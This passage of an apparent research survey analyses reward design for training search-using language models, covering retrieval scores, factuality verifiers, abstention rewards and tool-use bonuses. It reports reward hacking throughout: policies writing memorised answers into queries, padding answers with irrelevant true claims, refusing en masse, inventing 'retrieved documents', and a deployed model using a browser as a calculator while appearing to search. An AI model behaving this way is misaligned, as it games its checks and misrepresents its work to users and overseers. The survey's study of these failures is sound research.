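where M sets the overall scale. The logarithm makes small improvements count when precision is very low, as it usually is here. Multiplying by r^α holds back the precision term until recall is good, and a larger α holds it back more. With M = 1, the three example queries score as follows:

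| Query | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Broad | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The broad query now comes last at every setting, and α decides between the other two.

In training, α did not reliably control what the policy learned. Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 reviews published after November 2024, so that the reviews would not be in the starting model's training text. When the model wrote queries without reasoning, raising α from 0.5 to 1 increased recall from 67.9 to 70.4 per cent and the average number of results from 677 to 732, as intended. Raising it to 2 changed little. When the model reasoned freely before writing queries, raising α from 0.5 to 2 lowered recall from 61.1 to 56.0 per cent and returned fewer papers. OpenAI's much larger o3, which was not trained on this reward, found 68.7 per cent of the papers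 with 552 results per query, and its precision was about twice that of the best trained model.

Wang and colleagues also deduct points from a query that returns either nothing or at least 200,000 papers, and they deduct a further 20 points if it returns nothing. An outage would bring the same penalty if the software mistook it for an empty result. *QREF* (2026), which trains a model to refine another model's queries, has a similar hard penalty for rewrites that produce empty or malformed results. *QREF* runs both the original and the refined queries and compares which of the expected names and things each one finds. This rewards the policy for improving the search, whereas a plain recall reward would also reward it for questions that were easy to begin with.

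Another option is to reward the order of the results. NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, gives a relevant document at position k a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1), then divides the sum of the weights by the highest sum possible. If only one document is relevant, NDCG is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.29 when it ranks tenth and 0.10 when it ranks thousandth, while recall is the same in all three cases.

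A strict cut-off makes learning harder at the start. If the score counts only the first 10 results and no query in a group retrieves a relevant document there, the rewards are tied and GRPO gets no learning signal. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues trained on NDCG over 3,000 results in their general retrieval tasks but tested on NDCG over 10. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025) compromises by adding recall over 100 results to NDCG over 10. A policy that may search repeatedly can also raise recall by searching more. *DynaSearcher* (2025) subtracts a penalty for unnecessary searches to prevent this form of reward hacking.

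### Queries that already contain the answer

In another set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the policy to use the BM25 engine to find Wikipedia passages that answer a question. The reward was 5.0 if the first passage containing an accepted answer ranked in the top five, and fell in steps to −3.5 if no such passage appeared in the first 3,000.

The policy can raise this score by writing the answer into the query. One question is who founded the off-Broadway theatre where *Hair* had its premiere. A model that has memorized the answer, Joseph Papp, can search for "Joseph Papp" instead of looking for the theatre. BM25 then ranks passages containing his name near the top.

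To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet find and remove any answers in the policy's queries that it could not have derived from the question, then ran the cleaned queries again. According to the main text, 22.1 per cent of queries for Natural Questions contained such an answer, as did 41.5 per cent for TriviaQA and 4.6 per cent for SQuAD, a set of questions about given Wikipedia passages. An appendix gives higher rates of 33.4, 56.9 and 10.5 per cent, so the exact frequency is uncertain. Both counts rank the datasets in the same order and lead to the same conclusion. Removing the inserted answers eliminated most of the improvement on TriviaQA, left much of it on Natural Questions, and made little difference on SQuAD.

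Jiang and colleagues call this adaptive behaviour, and in a sense it is. The policy inserts answers most often on quiz questions, where its memory is probably good, and a wrong guess usually lowers its reward. But the reward was meant to measure how well a query finds evidence, and here it partly measures what the model already knew. Inserting answers can't help with facts the model never learned, which are the main reason for giving it a search engine. If the model remembers wrongly, it will search for support for its mistake.

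Matching on the answer's words also rewards passages that don't answer the question. For a question about which number *Star Trek* film was called *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two", so any passage containing the word "two" would earn the reward.

### A recommender in place of a search engine

*Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) applied the same idea to online shopping. The policy rewrites a customer's request, a fixed recommender looks up products, and the reward is the NDCG of the list it returns. The policy has no access to the recommender's workings or the product catalogue. Relevance labels came from existing Amazon datasets rather than live customers, and the same query always returned the same products. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO, scoring the first 1,000 results in training and the first 100 in testing.

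For short requests about video games, BM25 alone scored 12.44 on a 0–100 scale. Rewriting the requests with GPT-4o raised the score to 26.06, and rewriting them with the trained 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 33.89. One customer had typed only "play station 3", which found no relevant product. The trained model added storage sizes, "Blu-ray" and "used" or "new", and the score for that query rose to 78.53. The model had learned what sort of words product listings contain, even though it never saw the catalogue.

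Experiments with BLAIR, a dense retriever that learned to match customer reviews with products, show how far this adaptation can go. On long, conversational requests, training with an ordinary rewriting prompt mostly failed. With the larger BLAIR model, the policy scored 19.26 on video games, below the 24.86 for the customer's own words. Lin, Wang and Qian then told the model to write as if it were a customer reviewing the product after using it. With that prompt, training raised the score from 22.06 to 26.51, and the trained model also beat the customers' own words in the other three product categories tested. Fake reviews worked best as queries because BLAIR had learned from reviews. Reinforcement learning didn't discover this style by itself; the researchers supplied it in the prompt, and training made it effective.

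These runs excluded the four test categories from the training data, so the skill carried over to new kinds of product, which is different from carrying over to a new retriever. One comparison in the paper also needs correcting. A table of BM25 results on the long requests gives *Rec-R1* 26.51 for video games and a rival, ConvSearch-R1, 13.57, but the 26.51 matches the result with the larger BLAIR model. Elsewhere the paper gives 18.91 for *Rec-R1* with BM25, which is still ahead of ConvSearch-R1 but by much less.

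A more recent system, *R2QRec* (2026), has the policy write five queries at once, merges their results and bases the reward on the target product's position in the merged list. All five queries get the same advantage, as the searches in a *Search-R1* rollout do.

### Better searching or one engine's quirks

Jiang and colleagues put "hacking real search engines" in their subtitle, and Lin and colleagues describe the method in their survey as exploiting the retriever's behaviour. In one example from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the claim to check was "Ron Dennis is unemployed." BM25 returned pages about unemployment and missed the page on Dennis, a former Formula One team boss. The trained policy wrote an odd logical formula that contained his name four times, and his page came first, probably because the repetition outweighed the word "unemployed". Repeating a name works well on an engine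 that counts words, but there is no reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

Training helped much less with BGE, a dense retriever already trained on the HotpotQA question set, FEVER, and a large set of web searches called MS MARCO.

| Dataset | BM25 alone | BM25 with policy | BGE alone | BGE with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 44.2 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
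| MS MARCO | 44.8 | 53.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 |

The figures are NDCG over 10 results. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that BGE was already close to its best on these questions, and that rewording moves a query away from the phrasing BGE learned from. Contriever, a dense retriever that started out weaker, improved from 31.1 to 36.1 on science questions but only from 32.4 to 32.5 on health. They call the framework retriever-agnostic, which is true of the training method, since they applied it separately to each retriever. However, they did not test whether a trained policy works with a retriever it was not trained with.

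Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, did move finished policies between engines. They worked at the telecoms company LG Uplus with about 2,100 of its internal documents, and scored NDCG over three results:

| Query | Keyword engine | Page-image engine |
|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 72.90 | 73.84 |
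| Rewriter trained on this engine | 79.66 | 82.10 |
| Rewriter trained on a dense text engine | 10.28 | 42.29 |

The rewriter behind the collapse to 10.28 had also failed to improve results on its own engine, so it may have been a bad rewriter rather than an extremely specialised one. The safer conclusion is that a policy trained on one engine can perform far worse on another than no policy at all. Cha and colleagues recommend a separate rewriter for each engine.

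Two other papers also found that models specialise to the retriever they train with. In *When should I search more* (2026), results dropped significantly when the researchers switched retrievers, and policies trained with BM25 tended to pack every relevant keyword into one query. *CoHyDE* (2026) trains a rewriter and a dense retriever together to find software tools. Pairing that rewriter with an ordinary retriever made the search worse, because the rewriter had learned to write catalogue-style descriptions, while the ordinary retriever had learned from users' questions.

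Other 2026 results seem to show that a policy trained with one search engine can transfer to another. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) reports that, on one conversational dataset, a policy trained with BM25 did better on every measure with two dense retrievers than with BM25, without retraining. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) also reports higher success rates after replacing BM25 with a dense retriever built for the test collection. But both comparisons keep the policy and change the engine, so a stronger engine could account for the whole gain. On FEVER, BGE without a policy scores 16 points higher than BM25 with a trained one. A rewriter could therefore lower BGE's score by 15 points and still appear to transfer well. A fair test compares the policy's queries with the user's own words, both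 on the new engine.

In *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026), researchers trained a query planner with one dense retriever, used it unchanged with a range of others, and measured the gain over each retriever on its own. The planner consistently beat other ways of expanding a query. This is the best evidence that a policy trained on search results can learn a skill that carries over to other retrievers. The planner's task may explain this, since breaking a complicated request into simpler searches should help with almost any engine, while repeating a name helps only with some.

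## Scoring claims against search results

Biographies and long explanations have no answer key or list of relevant documents, but trainers can still reward a model based on how well evidence supports its claims. Researchers first developed this check to test finished models, then used the test score as a reward.

### From an answer to a count

Later methods follow the approach of FActScore (2023), which splits a biography into "atomic" facts, each holding a single piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and uses web search. It also rewrites vague references in claims and drops claims that don't bear on the question. Both methods assume that evidence could settle every claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) objects that most writing also contains material that nobody could prove true or false, so its tool extracts only verifiable claims.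 *VeriFastScore* (2025), which tries to speed up the tool, defines verifiable claims as descriptions of a single event or state, with any times, places and other details needed to identify it.

Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was the world's tallest structure until 1930. It is a lovely sight." A language model extracts two claims, one about the date and one about the height, and ignores the second sentence. The software sends each claim to a search engine, which typically returns about ten results. A language model then reads the results and labels each claim as supported or not. The answer's factual precision is F/T, where T is the total number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports.

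### Precision, detail and relevance

Precision alone makes a poor reward, because a model can reach 100 per cent by stating one safe fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used three terms:

r = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, B is 1 if a language model picks the answer over a reference model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The weights λ and μ scale the last two terms. A rollout in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

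The model being trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, which wrote from memory without a search tool. The researchers first trained it to imitate the most precise of ten sampled responses to each of 3,000 questions. They then ran a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with four rollouts for each of about 4,000 further questions. Across six test sets, average precision rose from 45.0 to 68.1 per cent, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 54.4 per cent of the time.

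Those results come from a run with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the main model had no separate reward for detail. Other weights gave very different models:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
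| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row has the best precision in the table but the least popular answers. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but barely related to the question. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling Wildes an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

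The arithmetic of the first term explains this. If an answer makes ten claims and the search supports eight, the term is 8/11, or 0.727. Adding five true statements about something else raises it to 13/16, or 0.813. More generally, adding a claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score whenever

p > F/(T + 1)

that is, whenever the new claim is safer than the answer's current score. A textbook generality nearly always passes, so it pays to add one to any imperfect answer.

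The relevance term discourages padding, but with μ = 0.1 it can lower the reward by only 0.1. Suppose the original answer beat the reference answer and the padded one doesn't. The original then earns 0.827, slightly more than the padded version's 0.813. With ten irrelevant additions instead of five, the padded version earns 18/21, or 0.857, which is more than the original. If the original would also have lost to the reference, padding loses no relevance bonus. Deleting the two unsupported claims would earn even more, 8/9 or 0.889 before any relevance bonus, but the policy would have to identify them first.

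### Support or contradiction

Search results can support a claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. VeriScore counts each claim as either supported or unsupported, so a true claim with no supporting page scores the same as a false one.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 0 if a language model finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. A false answer can therefore score 1 if the page that contradicts it was not retrieved. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) instead scores each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence supplied with the question.

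| What the evidence does | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Li and Ng's sentence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | adds to F and T | no effect | +1 |
| Leaves it unsettled | adds to T only | no effect | 0 |
| Contradicts it | adds to T only | whole answer gets 0 | −1 |

The middle row matters most because unsettled claims are far more common than contradicted ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked about 693,000 claims from a 14-billion-parameter model against a copy of Wikipedia. The evidence supported 79.6 per cent of them, contradicted 3.8 per cent and left 16.6 per cent unsettled. A test that accepts only supported claims would therefore reject about a fifth of the total, and about four-fifths of those rejected claims had no evidence against them.

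Some of those claims were presumably true but obscure, and a policy trained with a support test learns to leave them out. A contradiction test avoids this but lets through the claims that were presumably invented. If a model says a little-known chemist won a made-up prize, probably no web page denies it.

The choice of documents also affects which errors the binary reward can detect. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google using each question's reference answer as the query and stored up to ten pages per question. They dropped questions with fewer than three pages. During training, a BM25 index selected the eight passages from the stored pages that best matched the policy's answer. Because the pages are fixed, the reward is repeatable, unlike one based on live search. But the pages cover the topics in the reference answer, so they may not contradict a false statement about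 another aspect of the subject.

### All or nothing

The binary reward also differs from VeriScore in giving no partial credit, so a single false alarm from the verifier costs the whole reward. If the verifier wrongly rejects each true claim with probability e, independently of the others, an answer with n true claims passes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 2 per cent:

| True claims in the answer | Average share accepted | Chance that the whole answer passes |
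|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 90% |
| 15 | 98% | 74% |
| 30 | 98% | 55% |
| 50 | 98% | 36% |

Suppose two answers to the same question are entirely true, but one contains 30 claims and the other five, and the verifier wrongly rejects three claims in the long one. The precision term still scores the long answer higher, at 27/31 (0.871) compared with 5/6 (0.833) for the short one. The binary reward gives the long answer 0 and the short one 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues have their verifier read the whole answer at once instead of claim by claim, so its errors won't follow the formula exactly, but a longer answer still gives it more chances to make a mistake.

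Genuine errors create the same pressure, which can be useful in that case. Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward cut the number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped claims that were wrong.

The researchers compared their reward with one based on VeriScore. The first column shows the share of claims in long answers that were wrong, and the second shows the share of short answers that were wrong. AlpacaEval is a general chat benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

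| Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers the two rewards perform similarly, with scores of 29.5 and 29.2 per cent on one of the two test sets. The clearest difference is in general quality, which Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute to reward hacking because the VeriScore model drifted towards vague, high-level statements. But their account of this baseline doesn't mention a relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary to prevent this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also had a rule to stop training once any general benchmark dropped by more than 10 per cent, yet the VeriScore model they report is 23 per cent down on AlpacaEval. The comparison may therefore be unfair to VeriScore.

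Their ablations show that looking for contradictions is not enough by itself. When they rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model again produced true statements of little relevance. When they asked the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The binary reward can be hacked too, unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model is strong enough. With a weak penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained nothing for the verifier to contradict. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

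In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained models with each reward as baselines for their own method, and found much smaller gains. Their measure, VeriScore's F1, combines precision with a kind of recall. Nobody knows how many facts a complete answer should hold, so recall is F divided by an expected number of claims K, capped at 1. The table gives averages over five test sets.

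| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The change of measure can't explain why Qwen3-8B gained so much in one study and nothing in the other. Going from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1 from about 35 to 51 with K = 20. Differences in training probably account for the gap, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The Llama result suggests that both rewards can work, and about equally well.

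### Five methods on a common benchmark

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, is the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FLAME and FactAlign also score the claims in long answers, but they learn from preference data collected in advance. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning with rewards built for short questions that have an answer key.

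The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME again improved factual precision, but it did not preserve helpfulness as reported. Its win rate against ordinary training was 37.7 per cent, compared with the published 51.2. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, while a version retrained without part of the original data lost 2.6 points.

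They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them with the same judge and the same version of VeriScore. The test sets included 490 biographies, 248 other requests for facts, and TruthfulQA.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, other requests | Correct on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
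| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because training on short answers cut its biographies from 274 words to about three. FactGRPO made the only other significant improvement, raising F1 on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 when irrelevant claims were excluded. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

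FactGRPO's model already scored 23.6 per cent on TruthfulQA after the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning, so the search-based reward did not cause its large loss on that benchmark. On the long answers, too, the stage after imitation changed precision and F1 by less than three points for every method.

The reproduction is a weak test of FactGRPO. The researchers ran 400 updates, 11 per cent of the original budget, and trained only a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter), whereas the original run changed all the model's weights. The reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 updates to 0.718 in the last 80. In their evaluation under the original protocol, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the other requests, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. Amatya and colleagues say their results put a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve,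 but not on what the method can achieve.

Other limits apply to all five methods. For the common benchmark, the researchers used a single 8-billion-parameter model, adapters instead of full training, smaller budgets than the original papers, and four English datasets, and they trained each method only once. They wrote to all five groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released code, but only the FAITH group had replied by publication. It supplied missing data for FAITH's final stage and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

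### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use *filler* for claims that have supporting evidence but don't address the question. They found filler in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said it had no information, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The factuality term for this answer was 0.93. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple, and the factuality term was 0.84.

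These examples show that filler earns reward, but the 36 per cent figure doesn't show that the reward caused the filler. Every method that wrote long answers produced filler in 36 to 46 per cent of the 490 biographies (178 to 223), so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO, but on the other requests FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points against 12.7. The Suarez and Shaolin answers also came from a first run that had left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run that included it showed no measurable difference, which isn't surprising after so little training.

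VeriScore has related weaknesses. It counted "was a community leader" and "was an activist" as separate supported claims about the same person, along with a near-duplicate of the first. It also accepted bare song titles as claims. A policy could exploit these weaknesses by repeating itself or writing lists.

### Errors in the evidence and the verdict

All these scores depend on the verifier's source of evidence. Amatya and colleagues also checked the same biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent, and the other models that wrote long answers also lost about twenty percentage points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Changing the source affected the scores much more than any training method had, and it moved FactGRPO and FLAME from slightly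 below the untrained model to above it. A trainer who switched the evidence source would therefore change which answers earn higher rewards, even with the same formula.

The extracted claims also vary between runs. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted different lists of claims for more than half of them. In GRPO, that randomness alone would give different rewards to identical rollouts.

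Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected; they found support in the evidence for the other rejected claims. If those rates held for all claims, the untrained model's precision on biographies would be about 57 per cent, not 35 per cent. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims, and the two researchers agreed on only 78 per cent of the claims.

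Errors of this kind push a policy towards safe, well-documented statements. A true claim about an obscure person is much more likely to be rejected than a general statement about that person's profession. The audit covered a verifier that looks for supporting evidence, so it doesn't measure how often the contradiction check in the binary reward is wrong.

*FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce the damage by giving some verdicts more weight in training than others. It finds the sentences in the evidence that are most similar to the claim, then compares the verifier's score with and without them. If the score changes a lot, the verdict depended on those sentences and gets a large weight. If the score hardly changes, the verifier was probably relying on its own prior beliefs or on irrelevant text, and the verdict gets a smaller weight. A claim scores zero if the evidence doesn't settle it.

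### Rewards for abstaining

A policy can also avoid rejection by declining to answer. For short questions this may be what the trainer wants, and the binary reward gives "I don't know" a full 1 because no document contradicts it. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set about little-known people and things, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues forced it to answer every question, it scored 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 before training, so it had learned to hold back answers that were probably wrong without forgetting anything.

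The policy doesn't need such good judgement to maximize the reward. If its answer would pass with probability p, answering earns p on average and declining earns 1, so declining is never worse, even at p = 0.95. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which rarely declined, keeps the policy answering.

KnowRL sets the trade-off explicitly. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1, so an attempt is worth

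2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average. This is less than 1 whenever p is below two-thirds. On hard questions, where the model is nearly always below that level, it should refuse almost everything. Amatya and colleagues saw this happen in four runs, which ended with 97 to 100 per cent refusals. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the initial imitation stage. With both as the paper describes them, refusals stayed near 0.2 per cent.

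An accuracy score that leaves out refusals can hide such a collapse. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, KnowRL's released model improved from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent accuracy on the questions it answered, much as its paper reports. But refusals rose from 10.2 to 93.0 per cent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

When a question calls for a long answer, a model that refuses outright also withholds what it does know. Luo and colleagues tested training methods that teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and Qwen3-8B's average F1 dropped from 65.6 to 30.2. Their own method uses VeriScore to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then trains the model to write such labels itself and to leave unreliable material out of its final answer. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average F1 reached 69.1, and it rose to 70.6 after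 further training with a larger model as teacher.

### Searches per answer and rewards prepared offline

Checking claims one by one is slow. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu timed this on 50 answers, using a 14-billion-parameter model to both extract and verify the claims.

| Reward | Searches per answer | Time, one step after another | Time, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 198 s | 10.6 s |
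| VeriScore | 33 | 235 s | 10.9 s |
| Offline checklist and truthfulness model | 0 | 57 s | 2.0 s |

VeriScore's language model also processed about 336,000 tokens per answer, most of them presumably from search results. Li and colleagues used 64 questions per training update, with eight rollouts per question. At 33 searches per answer, each update would require about 17,000 searches.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to score one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by sending out claims and searches in parallel. They needed 32 H100 processors for the verifier alone, as many as for training the policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues skip extracting claims, which let them score two to four times as many answers in the same time as with VeriScore. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to check claims. The agent groups related claims, decides when another search is worthwhile,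 and reuses evidence it has already found.

Li and colleagues go further and remove search from the training loop. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, extract the claims and check them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. Removing duplicates and trivia from the supported claims leaves a checklist of about 11 facts per question. They also train a second model on the supported and contradicted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up. They leave out claims that the Wikipedia copy neither supports nor contradicts, so a missing page doesn't count for or against a claim.

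During training, the reward combines the share of the checklist that the answer covers, how often the answer gets those facts right, and the second model's average estimate for all the answer's claims. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show that each part corrects a fault in another. LongWiki is a set of questions built from Wikipedia.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
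| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% |
| FActScore, with search | 54.8% | 53.2% | 47.3% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |

The FActScore reward made the model more precise but less informative. The truthfulness model had a stronger effect of the same kind, and adding the checklist restored the lost facts. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the offline reward, because the FActScore test used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same 72-billion-parameter verifier that were used to prepare the checklists.

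Preparation took about 20 hours on four H100 processors. After that, computing the rewards for one update took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. A search service could no longer delay or interrupt training. Trainers can reuse the checklists in later runs. They can also inspect them for errors before training, which is impossible when the evidence arrives during the run.

The 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model was right only 83 per cent of the time on a balanced test of true and false claims, and a policy trained against it for long enough might learn which false claims it marks as true. The checklists also contain only facts that the starting model produced in one of its eight attempts, so the reward can teach a model to include more of the facts it can already produce, but not to report new ones. Li and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice, and suggest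 adding retrieval or human-written facts when the aim is to teach new knowledge.

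## Rewarding the act of searching

Trainers give models extra reward for using tools, whether or not the answer is correct, because some models would otherwise never learn to search. But a model can also earn this reward by appearing to search well without using anything it finds.

### Why trainers pay for searches

A model that can answer many questions from memory may start training with little tendency to search. When Song and colleagues trained a Llama model for *R1-Searcher* without the first stage, which rewards searching, the model answered the questions directly and did no retrieval.

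If a policy searches in 1 per cent of its rollouts, a group of eight has about a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of containing no searches, so training has none to reinforce. In the remaining groups, an outcome reward reinforces searching only if it leads to a better answer, which is unlikely while the policy still writes poor queries. A bonus for searching reinforces it immediately, even if the answer doesn't improve.

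In its first stage, *R1-Searcher* gives the same bonus for one search as for several, so the policy gains nothing by searching again. Keeping this stage short is important because the policy also gains nothing by reading the results. Song and colleagues used about 23 times as many questions in the next stage.

In the second stage, the reward is the F1 score of the answer, minus 2 if the format is wrong. A malformed rollout with a perfect answer gets −1, less than a well-formed rollout with a wrong answer. One of the format rules forbids the model to produce documents unless it has searched, because during development it had sometimes written its own "retrieved documents" without sending a query.

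Some policies learn to search without a bonus, as the Qwen models of Jin and colleagues and of Jayadas and colleagues did. When a model starts with poor search habits, demonstrations may work better than rewards. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) compares a policy first trained on demonstrations built around synthetic plans with two others, one first trained on ordinary demonstrations and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. All three searched more as training went on, but the other two never matched the first in number of searches or accuracy. The first policy may have learned more than persistence from its demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra searches caused the better answers.

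The opposite mistake is to reward a model for avoiding tools. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to use image-processing tools, originally had a reward term that gave its full score to a rollout with no tool calls. The policy soon stopped calling tools. The revised reward adds a bonus for making at least one call, and its tool-use score is zero for no calls, highest for one, and lower with each further call. This stopped the collapse, but the tool terms now favour one call even for an image that needs none or several.

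### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI has found a model in public use that used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described this as "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they class it as a new form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series.

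The sum may well be correct, but the model didn't look anything up in its apparent search. A bonus based only on the number of browser calls would reward this behaviour. However, Williams and colleagues don't say what reward or training task produced it, so we can't conclude that a tool-use bonus caused it.

Their paper is mainly about catching such behaviour before release. They take real conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. For misbehaviour such as calculator hacking, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers normally can't see.

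The researchers applied the audit retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it concerns a single behaviour that was fairly common.

Predicting how often it would happen was much harder. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 assistant turns. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, but the rate in real use was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 kinds of behaviour tracked. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

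Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was a separate software pipeline for generating the simulated replies, which they have since fixed. They also note that tools whose results depend on the outside world, such as search, are hard to simulate.

### Searches that don't affect the answer

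The same problem can occur when the tool really does search. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it *tool-call hacking* when a policy satisfies the format and answer rewards but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They consider search tools especially prone to this. If a program returns the wrong number, the mistake usually shows in the answer, but a model can ignore a web page and still answer correctly from memory.

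They describe two symptoms. One is that changing the search results in a meaningful way doesn't change the reasoning or the answer. The other is that the policy falls back on a narrow set of tools, which they measure as

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

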